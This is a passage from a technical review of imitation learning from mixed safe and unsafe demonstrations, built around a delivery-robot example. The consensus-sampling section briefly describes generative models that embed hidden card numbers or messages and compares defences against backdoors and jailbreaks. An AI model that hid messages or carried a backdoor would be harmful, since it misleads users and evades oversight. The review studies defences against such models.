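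Another test chained three tasks together, with three experts who were each good at one task and acted almost randomly on the others. ILEED scored 0.70, while the best single expert scored 0.44. When all three experts were good at all three tasks, ILEED scored slightly below them (0.89 against 0.94). ILEED also correctly ranked five groups of chess players from their moves alone.

All of these weak experts were erratic. A precise but unsafe expert can get a top score, because expertise in this model means agreement with an ideal policy learned from the same pool. For example, each driver might always stick to one route at the junctions where the seven careful drivers split over four safe routes. If the ideal policy is the shortcut, the unsafe drivers fit perfectly and the careful ones count as random, so the average loss is 1.13. If the ideal policy mixes the four safe routes in the proportions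 the careful drivers use, the loss is 1.43. Training therefore settles on the shortcut and gives the three unsafe drivers an expertise of 1 and the seven careful drivers 0.

Driver numbers do help in the alley that mostly shortcut drivers use, where the log has 30 fast passes and 14 slow ones. With one score per driver, the careful drivers get a high score from their driving at the ordinary junctions, and the same score applies in the alley. The total loss is 125 if the policy drives slowly there and 184 if it speeds, so it learns to drive slowly. If each driver instead has an independent score in every state, driving at the junctions doesn't affect the scores in the alley, and the policy copies the speeding majority. ILEED's state-dependent version falls somewhere between these extremes, depending on how similar its vectors for the junctions and the alley are.

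Pan and colleagues warn that ILEED's joint training can be unstable and end in degenerate solutions. They replace the random part of ILEED with an unknown second policy, which would describe the shortcut drivers exactly. But a model with two precise policies fits the log equally well if the policies swap roles, so something other than the log has to determine which one is ideal.

### Finding out which group is safe

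EM has the same limitation. It doesn't label the groups it finds, and swapping them doesn't change its formulas. In the two towns with identical logs, EM finds the same two groups, but the group that is careful in one town is unsafe in the other.

Inspecting one trip from each group may be enough to tell which group is safe. A reviewer who knows that shortcuts are dangerous could draw a random trip from each group and approve the group whose trip has fewer shortcuts. For the inconsistent drivers, if the trips are grouped correctly, this picks the safe group 99.8% of the time. Checking whether each trip has no shortcuts works less well, because 41% of trips in the safe group contain at least one.

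A reviewer who only learns whether each trip ended in a collision does much worse, because about 62% of unsafe trips have no collision and 5% of careful trips have one. The two inspected trips have the same outcome 61% of the time, so the reviewer can't tell which group is safe. The reviewer correctly identifies the safe group 36% of the time and mistakes the unsafe group for the safe one 3% of the time.

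In a similar approach, Hu and colleagues sorted the trajectories without using reward, then measured reward only for the policy trained on each group, which takes much less work than scoring every trajectory. On the benchmark's scale, where a fully trained policy scores about 100, this gave 83 on HalfCheetah and 87 on Hopper, compared with 56 and 52 for policies cloned from the whole pool. In principle, a developer could test each group's policy for safety in the same way.

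### When one inspected trip misleads

Inspection works only if the groups differ in safety, but sorting can just as easily separate trips by a harmless difference in style. Suppose each trip also includes 20 parked vans, and the driver passes all of them on the same side. These 20 choices outweigh those at the five junctions, so the trips would be grouped by passing side. If the careful trips and the unsafe trips are each split evenly between the two sides, 30% of the trips in each group are unsafe. Both inspected trips would then look safe 49% of the time, and only one would look safe 42% of the time. A clone of whichever group the reviewer approves would be no safer than a clone of the whole pool.

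Hu and colleagues saw something similar with four scripted experts. Each expert always fetched a particular numbered ball, and the balls swapped places at random. The method grouped the trajectories by the ball's location instead of its number, because going to a fixed place is easier to learn. It found the intended groups only when it started close to them.

Using too few groups can also mix safe and unsafe trips. In the earlier example of junctions with four safe routes, the best fit with two groups puts 20 of the 70 careful trips in with the 30 shortcut trips, because two groups of 50 leave less variety within the groups than separating the careful trips from the shortcut trips would. A reviewer who draws one trip from the mixed group has a 40% chance of drawing a careful one, and would then approve a group that is 60% unsafe.

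Using too many groups does less harm than using too few, because a safe group split in two is still safe, but it requires more inspections and leaves less data for each policy. Hu and colleagues got their best results by starting with slightly too many groups and merging the most similar ones. Other methods estimate the number of groups from the data. *Dataset Clustering for Improved Offline Policy Learning* (2024) reports an average agreement of 0.987 between its groups and the true sources, where 1 is perfect. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a new group whenever the existing ones fit a demonstration poorly.

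Experts who are only sometimes unsafe are harder to sort. If a driver takes shortcuts only on days when they are running late, the trips still fall into two groups, but sorting by driver number mixes them. If the driver takes the long way at the first three junctions, notices the time and takes the last two shortcuts, a single trip contains both safe and unsafe choices. EM assigns such a trip a 4.5% chance of being unsafe and groups it with the careful trips, where one random inspection would probably miss it.

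*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) addresses this by giving every step its own type, so that an expert can change aims partway through. EM combines how well each type explains the action with evidence from the surrounding context. This could separate the two halves of the late trip, but each step's type is inferred from less evidence. In the robot example, one shortcut with no context gives only a 79% probability of the unsafe type.

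### Recent work that measures safety

Most recent work on sorting and selecting demonstrations measures something other than safety. *On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a vector, rather than separate types, to describe the ability behind each trajectory, and uses that vector to imitate different policies and predict reward. *CUPID* (2025) selects robot demonstrations by their effect on the trained policy's success, and reports that intuitive measures of quality sometimes did worse than random selection.

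Two 2026 projects do measure harm, but both separate the data by known outcomes instead of discovering groups in it. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), mixing successful runs with collisions produced the highest collision rate of the methods compared. Learning from both types of run but keeping them separate reduced collisions by 5.34% in the hardest setting, compared with cloning only the successes.

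In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) built a simulator add-on that tracks force, heat and water damage to the robot and every object around it, on a scale from 100 (intact) to 0 (destroyed). They used the readings to discourage a learner from copying harmful demonstrations. Showing the readings live to the robot's operators also made their demonstrations significantly safer on several tasks.

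## Inferring safety constraints from the pool

Sorting the trips into groups doesn't tell the developer which group is safe. A learner that knows the reward can also use the fact that each careful driver gives up five minutes on every trip. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers constraints from this kind of forgone reward. It takes the reward as given, looks for behaviour that would have earned the experts more, and treats the behaviour they passed up as forbidden.

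### From forgone reward to a constraint

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) presents an early version of the idea. The method divides space into cells and generates trajectories that do the task more efficiently than the expert did. Every cell on a demonstration counts as safe, and every better trajectory must pass through at least one unsafe cell, or the expert would have taken it. For the robot, a careful trip has 31 faster alternatives, one for each combination of routes with at least one shortcut. One of these differs from the careful trip only by the shortcut at the third junction, so that shortcut must be unsafe. The same reasoning applies to the other four shortcuts.

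Most later methods use probabilities instead. They assume that experts favour trajectories with high reward, among those that the constraint allows:

$$P(\tau\mid\phi)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\phi(\tau)}{Z(\phi)},\qquad \phi(\tau)=\prod_t\phi(s_t,a_t).$$

The feasibility $\phi(s,a)$ runs from 0 for a forbidden action to 1 for an allowed one. $\beta$ sets how strongly experts pursue reward, and $Z(\phi)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories. This is the maximum-entropy model, which assumes that experts choose as randomly as their rewards and constraints permit. Training adjusts $\phi$ to maximize the probability of the recorded trajectories.

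Suppose each minute saved earns the robot a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 1. Without a constraint, the model gives each shortcut a probability of 73%, so a trip with no shortcuts has a probability of 0.14%, compared with 100% under a ban on shortcuts. Seventy such trips are overwhelming evidence for the ban, provided the drivers want speed.

Real tasks have too many trajectories to sum, so the methods estimate $Z$ with the help of a policy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a loop that most of them share:

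1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can within the current constraint, which at first forbids nothing.
2. Raise the feasibility of what the experts did and lower the feasibility of what the policy does.
3. Repeat until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

The second step follows the gradient of the log-likelihood,

$$\nabla\log P(D)=\sum_{\tau\in D}\nabla\log\phi(\tau)-|D|\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\phi(\tau)\big].$$

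Given only the 70 careful trips, the robot first takes all five shortcuts. None of those trips includes a shortcut, so the shortcuts' feasibility falls, and in later rounds the robot takes the long way. The methods also penalise constraints that forbid too much, since a ban on everything nobody demonstrated would fit the trips equally well.

### The effect of one unsafe trip

Adding a single trip with five shortcuts to 99 careful ones rules out every hard constraint that forbids any of those shortcuts. Under a hard constraint, $\phi$ is either 0 or 1, so a trip that includes a forbidden action has a likelihood of zero. The likelihood of the pool is the product of the likelihoods of its trips, so one such trip makes it zero, however many careful trips support the constraint.

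The best remaining fit is a constraint that forbids nothing at the junctions, so a robot that maximises speed under it takes the unsafe shortcut at every junction and averages 0.5 collisions per trip. A plain clone of the same pool, whose unsafe share is 1%, averages 0.005.

A bad trip with fewer shortcuts does less damage. If the one bad trip takes a shortcut only at the third junction, the fit has to permit that shortcut but can still forbid the other four. The robot then takes one shortcut on every trip and averages 0.1 collisions.

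The 2018 method would at least give the developer a warning. It treats every demonstrated route as safe and requires each faster alternative to a careful trip to contain an unsafe cell. When the pool contains both kinds of trip, no assignment of cells satisfies both conditions. The developer can then conclude that the drivers do not all obey one constraint while pursuing the same reward, but not which drivers break it. The likelihood method returns an empty constraint without any such warning.

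### How far soft constraints help

In continuous tasks, a neural network usually computes $\phi$, and its output is never exactly 0 or 1. No trip then has a likelihood of zero, and the result depends on how common shortcuts are, because the fit is best when the policy takes them as often as they occur in the pool. For the robot, the odds of a shortcut in the pool are 3 to 7. The model's odds are $e\,\phi$, so matching the pool gives the shortcut a feasibility of 0.16. A policy that follows the model takes 1.5 shortcuts per trip and has as many collisions as the clone.

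Gaurav and colleagues instead infer a limit on average cost, which would also allow the pool's average of 1.5 shortcuts per trip. The table shows collisions per trip for a robot that goes as fast as its inferred constraint allows.

| Unsafe trips among 100 | Hard constraint | Soft constraint | Plain clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

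Soft constraints keep the harm proportional to the share of unsafe demonstrations, which removes the worst effect of a single unsafe trip. But they still leave the robot no safer than one trained by behavioral cloning.

A developer could do better by forbidding any action with a feasibility below 0.5. The robot would then take the long way for any unsafe share up to 58%, whereas methods that follow the majority fail at 50%. The extra tolerance comes from knowing the reward. If 73% of unconstrained drivers would take a shortcut and only half do, something is probably holding the others back. The 58% limit depends heavily on $\beta$, though. If drivers care little about time, so that $\beta$ is close to 0, the cut-off works only up to an unsafe share of 33%, and the developer cannot tell the right value of $\beta$ from the log.

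Tests with flawed demonstrations support the same conclusion. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) made simulated experts take random actions, so that some of their trajectories broke the true constraint. As these violations increased, the learned policies broke the constraint significantly more often and earned less reward. The paper leaves a robust method to future work. The experiment did not cover experts who repeat the same violation, as the shortcut drivers do.

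### Allowing only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

Lindner and colleagues take a more cautious approach with CoCoRL (convex constraint learning for reinforcement learning). It allows only what the experts did, in any proportions, and so it does not need to know what they wanted. CoCoRL describes each demonstrated policy $\pi_i$ by its average features $f(\pi_i)$. For the robot, these could be five numbers, each giving the fraction of trips with a shortcut at one junction. The permitted policies are

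$$S=\Big\{\pi:\ f(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i f(\pi_i),\ \ \lambda_i\ge0,\ \ \sum_i\lambda_i=1\Big\}.$$

Geometrically, this is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. CoCoRL assumes that cost is a weighted sum of the features, so a mixture of policies has the same mixture of their costs:

$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i J_c(\pi_i)\le\max_i J_c(\pi_i).$$

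If every demonstration stays within the limit $b$, so does every permitted policy. The proof holds even if the demonstrations are inefficient. But if one demonstration is unsafe, the inequality guarantees only that the learned policy is no less safe than the least safe demonstration.

The robot would reach that worst case. Its careful trips are at (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and its unsafe ones at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so the hull is the line between them. The fastest policy on the line is the unsafe end, with 0.5 collisions per trip. The number of trips at each end doesn't change the hull, so one unsafe trip is as harmful as 30. The software builds the hull by repeatedly adding the demonstration furthest from it, so an unusual unsafe trip would be among the first added.

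Driver numbers can limit the damage from an occasional lapse. Suppose a careful driver takes all five shortcuts on one trip in ten. The driver's average over the ten trips is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which adds at most 0.05 collisions per trip. Without driver numbers, the bad trip must count as a separate demonstration, and the robot can copy it every time.

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL only with safe demonstrations. On 10-by-10 grids with limits on visits to ten of the cells, it returned safe policies in all 100 random runs. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning each returned some unsafe policies, although one of them was given the experts' true rewards. In a simulated road intersection, CoCoRL also stayed safe when it learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high return. Lindner and colleagues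 name the assumption that demonstrations are safe as the method's main limitation.

### Experts who want different things

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents MOCI, which distinguishes experts, such as careful and unsafe drivers, by their apparent preferences. It uses expectation-maximisation to group unlabelled trajectories and infers a reward for each group. MOCI infers one set of forbidden states for all experts, whereas MMICRL infers a separate constraint for each type.

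MOCI does not account for unsafe demonstrations. It considers a state for the forbidden set only if no expert ever visited it, so a single visit permanently excludes that state from the set. Given the robot's pool, it would probably treat the disregard for danger as a preference, finding seven drivers who prefer the longer route and three who prefer speed, with no constraint on either group. Shah and colleagues also note that MOCI cannot represent a rule that experts occasionally break, such as a speed limit.

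The test of MOCI used small grids with water that nobody could enter. One simulated expert preferred to walk on grass and the other on rocks, and each supplied ten trajectories. On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error in recovering the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. If every cell is either forbidden or allowed, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong cell out of 25, and 0.25 means about six.

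The sorting probably contributed little to this lead. Over 50 runs, MOCI had an error of 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 with only one, and both figures varied by more than 0.03 from run to run. MOCI also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither expert had entered them.

### Confidence in the constraint

A learner with few demonstrations could allow for its uncertainty by inferring a stricter constraint. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 70%, and the method aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

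The method treats $\phi(\tau)$ as the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe. A neural network compares the trajectory with every demonstration and produces a probability distribution over this fraction. At 70% confidence, the method uses the value that the true fraction has a 70% probability of exceeding. With few demonstrations, the distribution is wide, so this value is low and the constraint is strict. More demonstrations narrow the distribution and allow a looser constraint.

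Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues ran each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, the rate of constraint violations during training fell below 30% in four of five simulated robot tasks. Every method failed on the fifth, a pole-balancing task. In one walking task, they raised the confidence in steps from 30% to 90%, which reduced both violations and reward. At 80% confidence, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the reward while violations stayed below 20%.

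This method also assumes that all demonstrations are safe. The researchers kept only simulated trajectories that obeyed the true constraint, and they list the assumption of infallible experts as a limitation. The confidence level accounts for uncertainty from limited data, but not for uncertainty about whether the data are safe. Ten times as many trips from the same ten drivers would make the method more confident, even though 30% of the pool would still be unsafe.

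### Learning a boundary without unsafe examples

A classifier for safe and unsafe states normally needs examples of both. Two methods from 2026 generate the unsafe examples themselves, and both assume the demonstrations are safe.

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, use the learner's own early behaviour. They train a barrier function $h(s)$, which should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It also has to limit how fast a robot may approach the boundary. In the simplest version, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, each step from $s$ to $s'$ must satisfy

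$$h(s')\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s).$$

If $h$ measures the distance to a wall and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the robot may halve its distance at each step, from four metres to two to one, but it never reaches the wall.

The method learns from recorded states, without actions or safety labels. It treats all the experts' states as safe and all the learner's as unsafe, and fits $h$ by adversarial imitation. Vishwakarma and colleagues added the barrier to GAIL and to MPAIL, a similar method that plans ahead. They trained each version in simulation, then ran it 20 times on a real robot with obstacles in new positions.

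| Method | Collisions, no barrier | Collisions, with barrier | Reached goal, no barrier | Reached goal, with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The barrier prevented collisions in both cases, but GAIL with a barrier almost never completed the task. Zero collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 14%. In simulation, the barrier cut the collision rate to zero, from 20.5% for GAIL and 12.3% for MPAIL.

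Although the demonstrations are called "unlabelled", the method in effect labels them all as safe. On the robot's pool, it would classify the shortcuts as safe. Vishwakarma and colleagues point out that known unsafe demonstrations could be added to the unsafe examples instead, but they did not test this, and someone would first have to identify those demonstrations.

The other method, CF-KKT, generates its unsafe examples in a learned model of the environment (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026, *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*). It slightly changes an expert's actions and uses the model to predict the outcome. If the changed actions would have earned more reward than the expert's, including an estimate of future reward, the method treats them as a violation.

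This inference is valid when the expert's trajectory is the best one that satisfies the constraint, because any better trajectory must then break the constraint somewhere. The proof also requires exact predictions and an exact estimate of future reward, but a learned model only approximates both.

Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also receives trajectories from policies that may break the constraint. They measured the overlap between the inferred and true unsafe regions in four mazes, on a scale from 0 to 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. They then planned routes with each constraint and measured the share of time steps that violated the true constraint. Even routes planned with the true constraint had some violations, because the controller cut across corners.

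| Maze | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | True constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

In five simulated robot tasks, CF-KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. On the four-legged BlockedAnt, for example, CF-KKT had violations in 15 out of 1,000 steps, compared with 82 for ICSDICE.

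CF-KKT needs demonstrations that are both safe and optimal, and the robot's pool would give it contradictory training signals. Swapping a shortcut into a careful trip makes the trip faster, so the method would learn from the 70 careful trips that shortcuts are violations. It would learn from the 30 unsafe trips that the same shortcuts are safe. The weights in the loss would determine which signal prevails, and Zhang and colleagues had to adjust those weights for each environment. If a careful driver overlooked a quick and safe street, the method would make the opposite error and treat that street as forbidden.

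### Reusing a constraint on a different vehicle

One reason to infer a constraint rather than copy behaviour is to reuse it in a new task. A ban is more reliable than a penalty when the reward changes. A penalty of 1.1 minutes per shortcut makes the robot take the long way when a shortcut saves one minute. If roadworks raise the saving to two minutes, the robot takes the shortcut, whereas a ban would still stop it. Lindner and colleagues saw this kind of failure in their driving tests, where combining learned penalties with a new reward substantially increased violations.

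A change of vehicle is harder to handle. ICRL researchers had usually assumed that the inferred constraint marks failures themselves, such as the position of a tree. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proved that it marks a larger region called the backward reachable tube, which contains all the states from which failure is unavoidable.

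An expert who never hits the tree also never enters a state from which hitting it is unavoidable. The demonstrations are therefore the same whether the expert is avoiding only the tree or the whole region of such states around it. ICRL forbids states that an unconstrained policy visits but the experts never do, so it forbids the whole region. The proof assumes a perfect solver and experts who together visit every state outside the region.

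Qadri and colleagues checked the result with two simulated cars that had to steer around a circular obstacle, using about 200 pairs of start and goal positions. One car had less than half the other's range of control over speed and steering. For both cars, the inferred constraint resembled the region that a separate numerical solver computed, and the region was larger for the less agile car.

The size of the forbidden region affects how well a constraint can be reused. Suppose the delivery robot needs four metres to stop from full speed when loaded and one metre when empty. A constraint learned from loaded trips forbids driving at full speed within four metres of a wall. The empty robot could safely come three metres closer at full speed, so the constraint makes it needlessly slow.

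A constraint learned from empty trips forbids full speed only within one metre of the wall. The loaded robot can use this constraint safely if it plans the whole trip and accounts for its own stopping distance, because it then starts to brake early enough. A filter that checks only the current state would fail, because it would allow full speed three metres from the wall, when the loaded robot could no longer stop in time.

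Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them forbid, which should roughly match the actual failure states. Learning from a pool that mixes loaded and empty trips has a similar but unintended effect if the log omits the load. The empty trips pass at full speed through places where a loaded robot would crash, so the learner has to accept those places as safe. The learned policy can then send a loaded robot into a wall even if every trip in the pool was safe.

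## Acting only where the experts agree

Most methods for inferring constraints treat one unsafe trip as evidence that its shortcuts are allowed. Consensus sampling, a method from Kalai and colleagues, instead favours an output that several experts would probably have produced, and abstains if it finds none. It needs no reward and no definition of what is unsafe, but someone has to specify how many experts are safe.

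### How consensus sampling works

Kalai and colleagues designed the method for generative models, such as several language models that answer the same prompt. It takes $k$ probability distributions $p_1,\dots,p_k$ over possible outputs, the number $s$ of them assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. The safe distributions do not have to be identified, but the method must be able to sample from each distribution and compute the probability it assigns to any output.

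Each round has four steps:

1. Pick one of the $k$ distributions at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
2. Compute the probability of $y$ under all $k$ distributions, and sort these from the smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to the largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. Accept $y$ with probability
$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i\le s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(y)}.$$
4. If $y$ fails, start another round. After $R$ failed rounds, abstain.

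If only a few distributions give an output high probability, they raise the average over all $k$ but not the average of the $s$ smallest, so the output is usually rejected.

The denominator in step 3 is also the probability that a round proposes $y$, so it cancels. Each round therefore outputs $y$ with probability $g(y)=\frac1s\sum_{i\le s}p_{(i)}(y)$ and outputs anything at all with probability $Z=\sum_y g(y)$. The chance of abstaining is $(1-Z)^R$.

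### Why unsafe experts have limited influence

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe outputs, and let $q(U)$ be the probability that the method produces one. The chance that at least one of $R$ rounds succeeds is at most $R$ times the chance for a single round, so

$$q(U)=\big(1-(1-Z)^R\big)\frac{g(U)}{Z}\ \le\ R\,g(U).$$

For every output, the $s$ smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities from any fixed group of $s$ distributions. One such group consists of the $s$ distributions with the lowest risk. Writing $p_{(i)}(U)$ for the $i$-th lowest risk, this gives

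$$q(U)\ \le\ R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U).$$

The risk is at most $R$ times the mean risk of the safest $s$ distributions. The other $k-s$ can be anything, including ones an adversary built to cause harm. Kalai and colleagues show that such an adversary has no more power than someone who sees $R$ samples from the safe distributions and either picks one of them or forces the method to abstain.

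The proof does not promise an answer, because a method that always abstains has zero risk. How often consensus sampling answers depends on overlap, which for a group of distributions $S$ is

$$\Delta(S)=\sum_y\min_{i\in S}p_i(y).$$

Overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if no output is possible under all of them. If more than half of the distributions are safe, and some $k-s+1$ of the safe ones have overlap $\Delta$, the chance of abstaining is at most $(1-\Delta/s)^R$. The bound on risk holds even without a safe majority, but the method may then abstain almost every time.

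Kalai and colleagues tested the method with an image generator. Two sources produced ordinary images, and the third invisibly embedded a made-up 20-digit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. With $s=2$, consensus sampling returned no hidden numbers on 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

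Zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 12%. The test was also easy, since the third source gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image 0. Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check. In a second test, on random 64-bit strings, the method suppressed long hidden messages much more than short ones. A safe source produces a one-bit "secret" by chance half the time, so agreement between sources is not evidence that the secret is absent.

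### Ten clones of ten drivers

Kalai and colleagues' theorem holds for any set of distributions, including a set of cloned policies, though they do not discuss imitation learning. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) presents a related method in which the learner queries several experts and can follow the majority of those who are confident. That method requires experts who can answer queries. With a fixed pool of demonstrations, a developer could instead clone each expert separately and run consensus sampling on the clones.

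Acting only where the experts agree requires knowing which expert gave each demonstration. If the robot's log has driver numbers, the developer can train ten clones, one per driver, on ten trips each. Suppose the clones are slightly imperfect, so that the seven careful ones take the shortcut with probability 0.01 and the other three with probability 0.95. A robot that picked a clone at random would take the shortcut 29.2% of the time (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.95).

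With $s=7$, the seven smallest probabilities for the shortcut are all 0.01. For the long way, three are 0.05 and four are 0.99, and the average of all seven is 0.587.

| In one round | Shortcut | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being proposed | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| Chance of passing, once proposed | 3.4% | 82.9% |
| Chance of both | 1.0% | 58.7% |

A round therefore ends with an action 59.7% of the time. With $R=5$ rounds, the robot abstains at 1.1% of junctions (0.403⁵) and takes the shortcut at 1.7% (0.989 × 0.010 / 0.597). If a person takes over and drives the long way whenever the robot abstains, the robot averages 0.008 collisions per trip, compared with 0.15 when choosing a clone at random.

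The theorem's guarantees are looser than these results, allowing shortcuts at up to 5% of junctions (5 × 0.01) and abstention at up to 46% ($(1-1/7)^5$). No rule that always chooses an action could guarantee, for every possible group of seven clones, a risk below $1/Z$ (here 1.67) times the group's mean risk. Consensus sampling comes very close to that limit here.

Taking the most common action does even better at these junctions, because it never takes a shortcut. Separate clones help in the alley where most of the records show speeding. A method that counts records learns to speed there, whereas consensus sampling counts each driver once. If every careful clone has learned to drive slowly from its driver's two passes, the vote is still seven to three for driving slowly.

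Driver numbers are essential to this method. If a developer without them split the 100 trips at random into ten parts and cloned each part, each part would contain about three unsafe trips, so all ten clones would take the shortcut about 30% of the time. The clones would agree almost perfectly, and consensus sampling would reproduce the shortcuts. Clustering the trips first gives two clones, one careful and one unsafe. With $k=2$ and $s=1$, the robot then takes a shortcut at only 4.4% of junctions, but it abstains at 73%.

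### When the number of safe experts is wrong

The developer has to choose $s$, and overestimating it by even one does serious damage. The table shows results for $R=5$ at an ordinary junction and at a junction where the careful drivers split across four safe routes (two, two, two and one). At the second junction, each clone always takes its own driver's route.

| $s$ | Shortcut, careful clones agree | Abstains | Shortcut, four safe routes | Abstains |
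|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8% | 17.4% | 0% | 100% |
| 7 (correct) | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 16.7% | 0.1% | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| 9 | 24.4% | under 0.1% | 39.3% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 29.2% | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |

At the ordinary junction, setting $s$ too low mostly leads to extra calls for help. Kalai and colleagues write that a smaller $s$ gives safer outputs. This is true of the guarantee, but the actual rate of shortcuts can rise a little, as it does when $s$ drops from 7 to 4, because the stricter rule rejects more of the long ways.

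With four safe routes and the correct $s$, the robot always abstains, because at most two careful clones share a route and the abstention bound requires four to overlap. Always abstaining is safe if stopping is safe, but it has no practical use. With $s=8$, only the shortcut has enough support, so the robot takes the shortcut whenever it acts, and does so more often than a clone of the whole pool does.

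If only three of the ten drivers are careful, the robot should use $s=3$. It then takes the shortcut at 4.4% of junctions and abstains at 73%. If the developer wrongly assumed that most drivers were careful and kept $s=7$, the robot would take the shortcut at 91% of junctions, compared with 67% if it followed a randomly chosen clone. The developer cannot tell from the pooled demonstrations which value is right, because the same log could come from a town where the long way is dangerous.

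Shared faults are another problem, because the method can remove a habit that three of the ten drivers have but not one that all ten share. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in many models, than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once.

### From one decision to a whole trip

The theorem covers one output at a time, and Kalai and colleagues warn that risk accumulates over repeated use. With a 1.7% chance of a shortcut at each junction, the robot takes at least one shortcut on 8% of its trips, and on 57% of trips with 50 junctions. Part of this risk comes from the clones, because even a single careful clone would take at least one shortcut on 39% of 50-junction trips.

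Abstentions also accumulate over a trip. At an abstention rate of 1.1% per junction, 5% of five-junction trips and 41% of 50-junction trips include a call for help. A company running 1,000 five-junction trips a day would get about 53 calls.

The robot could instead apply consensus sampling to whole trips. One clone would propose a complete route, and each of the other clones would calculate the route's probability by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the individual decisions. This works well because the careful clones are identical. The robot abstains on 1.4% of trips and takes a shortcut on 4.9%, both lower than when it decides junction by junction.

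But careful drivers rarely drive in exactly the same way. Suppose each trip passes 20 parked vans, and each driver has a unique, fixed pattern of passing them on the left or right. No two clones would produce the same trip, so the robot would abstain every time, even though all seven careful clones agree about the junctions. If it decided van by van, it would abstain at no more than 1.4% of vans, but up to 25% of trips would still include an abstention.

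Small differences have a similar effect. If one clone passes each van on the left 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, their overlap is 60% for one van, 33% for five and 6.5% for 20. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which language models overlapped very little on long texts, even when trained with the same method. They suggest training models towards a common reference distribution to raise the overlap. The robot's developer could leave the vans out of the description of a trip if the side on which the robot passes them makes no difference to safety.

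A robot that decides step by step, rather than over whole trips, can also begin one driver's manoeuvre and finish another's. The combination may be dangerous even if each driver's plan is safe.

### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant that never abstains. It records rejected outputs and, after $R$ failed rounds, chooses one of them. It first narrows them to the $s$ or fewer that came closest to passing. For each of these, it then adds up the $k-s$ largest probabilities that the distributions gave it, and returns the output with the highest total.

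The bound on risk gains a second part:

$$q(U)\le R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U)+(1-Z)^R\,\rho(U),$$

where $\rho(U)$ is the chance that this final choice is unsafe. The paper treats the second part as negligible for large $R$. That is reasonable when the distributions overlap a lot, but when $Z$ is near zero the second part is close to $\rho(U)$ itself.

The change does little harm at the robot's ordinary junctions. In the 1.1% of cases where consensus sampling would abstain, the variant takes the long way 83% of the time, and shortcuts rise only from 1.7% to 1.8% of junctions. But the final step favors actions that clones choose with high probability. If the unsafe clones took the shortcut with probability 0.999 instead of 0.95, the variant would take it in 99.8% of the cases where consensus sampling would abstain.

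Results are much worse at the junction with four safe routes. No output ever passes there, so the final choice always determines the route. Three clones support the shortcut and at most two support any one safe route, so the shortcut wins whenever it is among the five proposals. The robot takes the shortcut 83% of the time, whereas ordinary consensus sampling would always have stopped there.

The researchers ran the experiments on simulated distributions based on the outputs of three Qwen language models. They measured the share of runs in which a safe model produced the final answer, so an abstention counted as a failure. Subtracting the shares of safe answers and abstentions from 100% gives the share of runs in which an unsafe model answered.

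| Unsafe models | Consensus: safe model | Unsafe model | Abstained | Reliable: safe model | Unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
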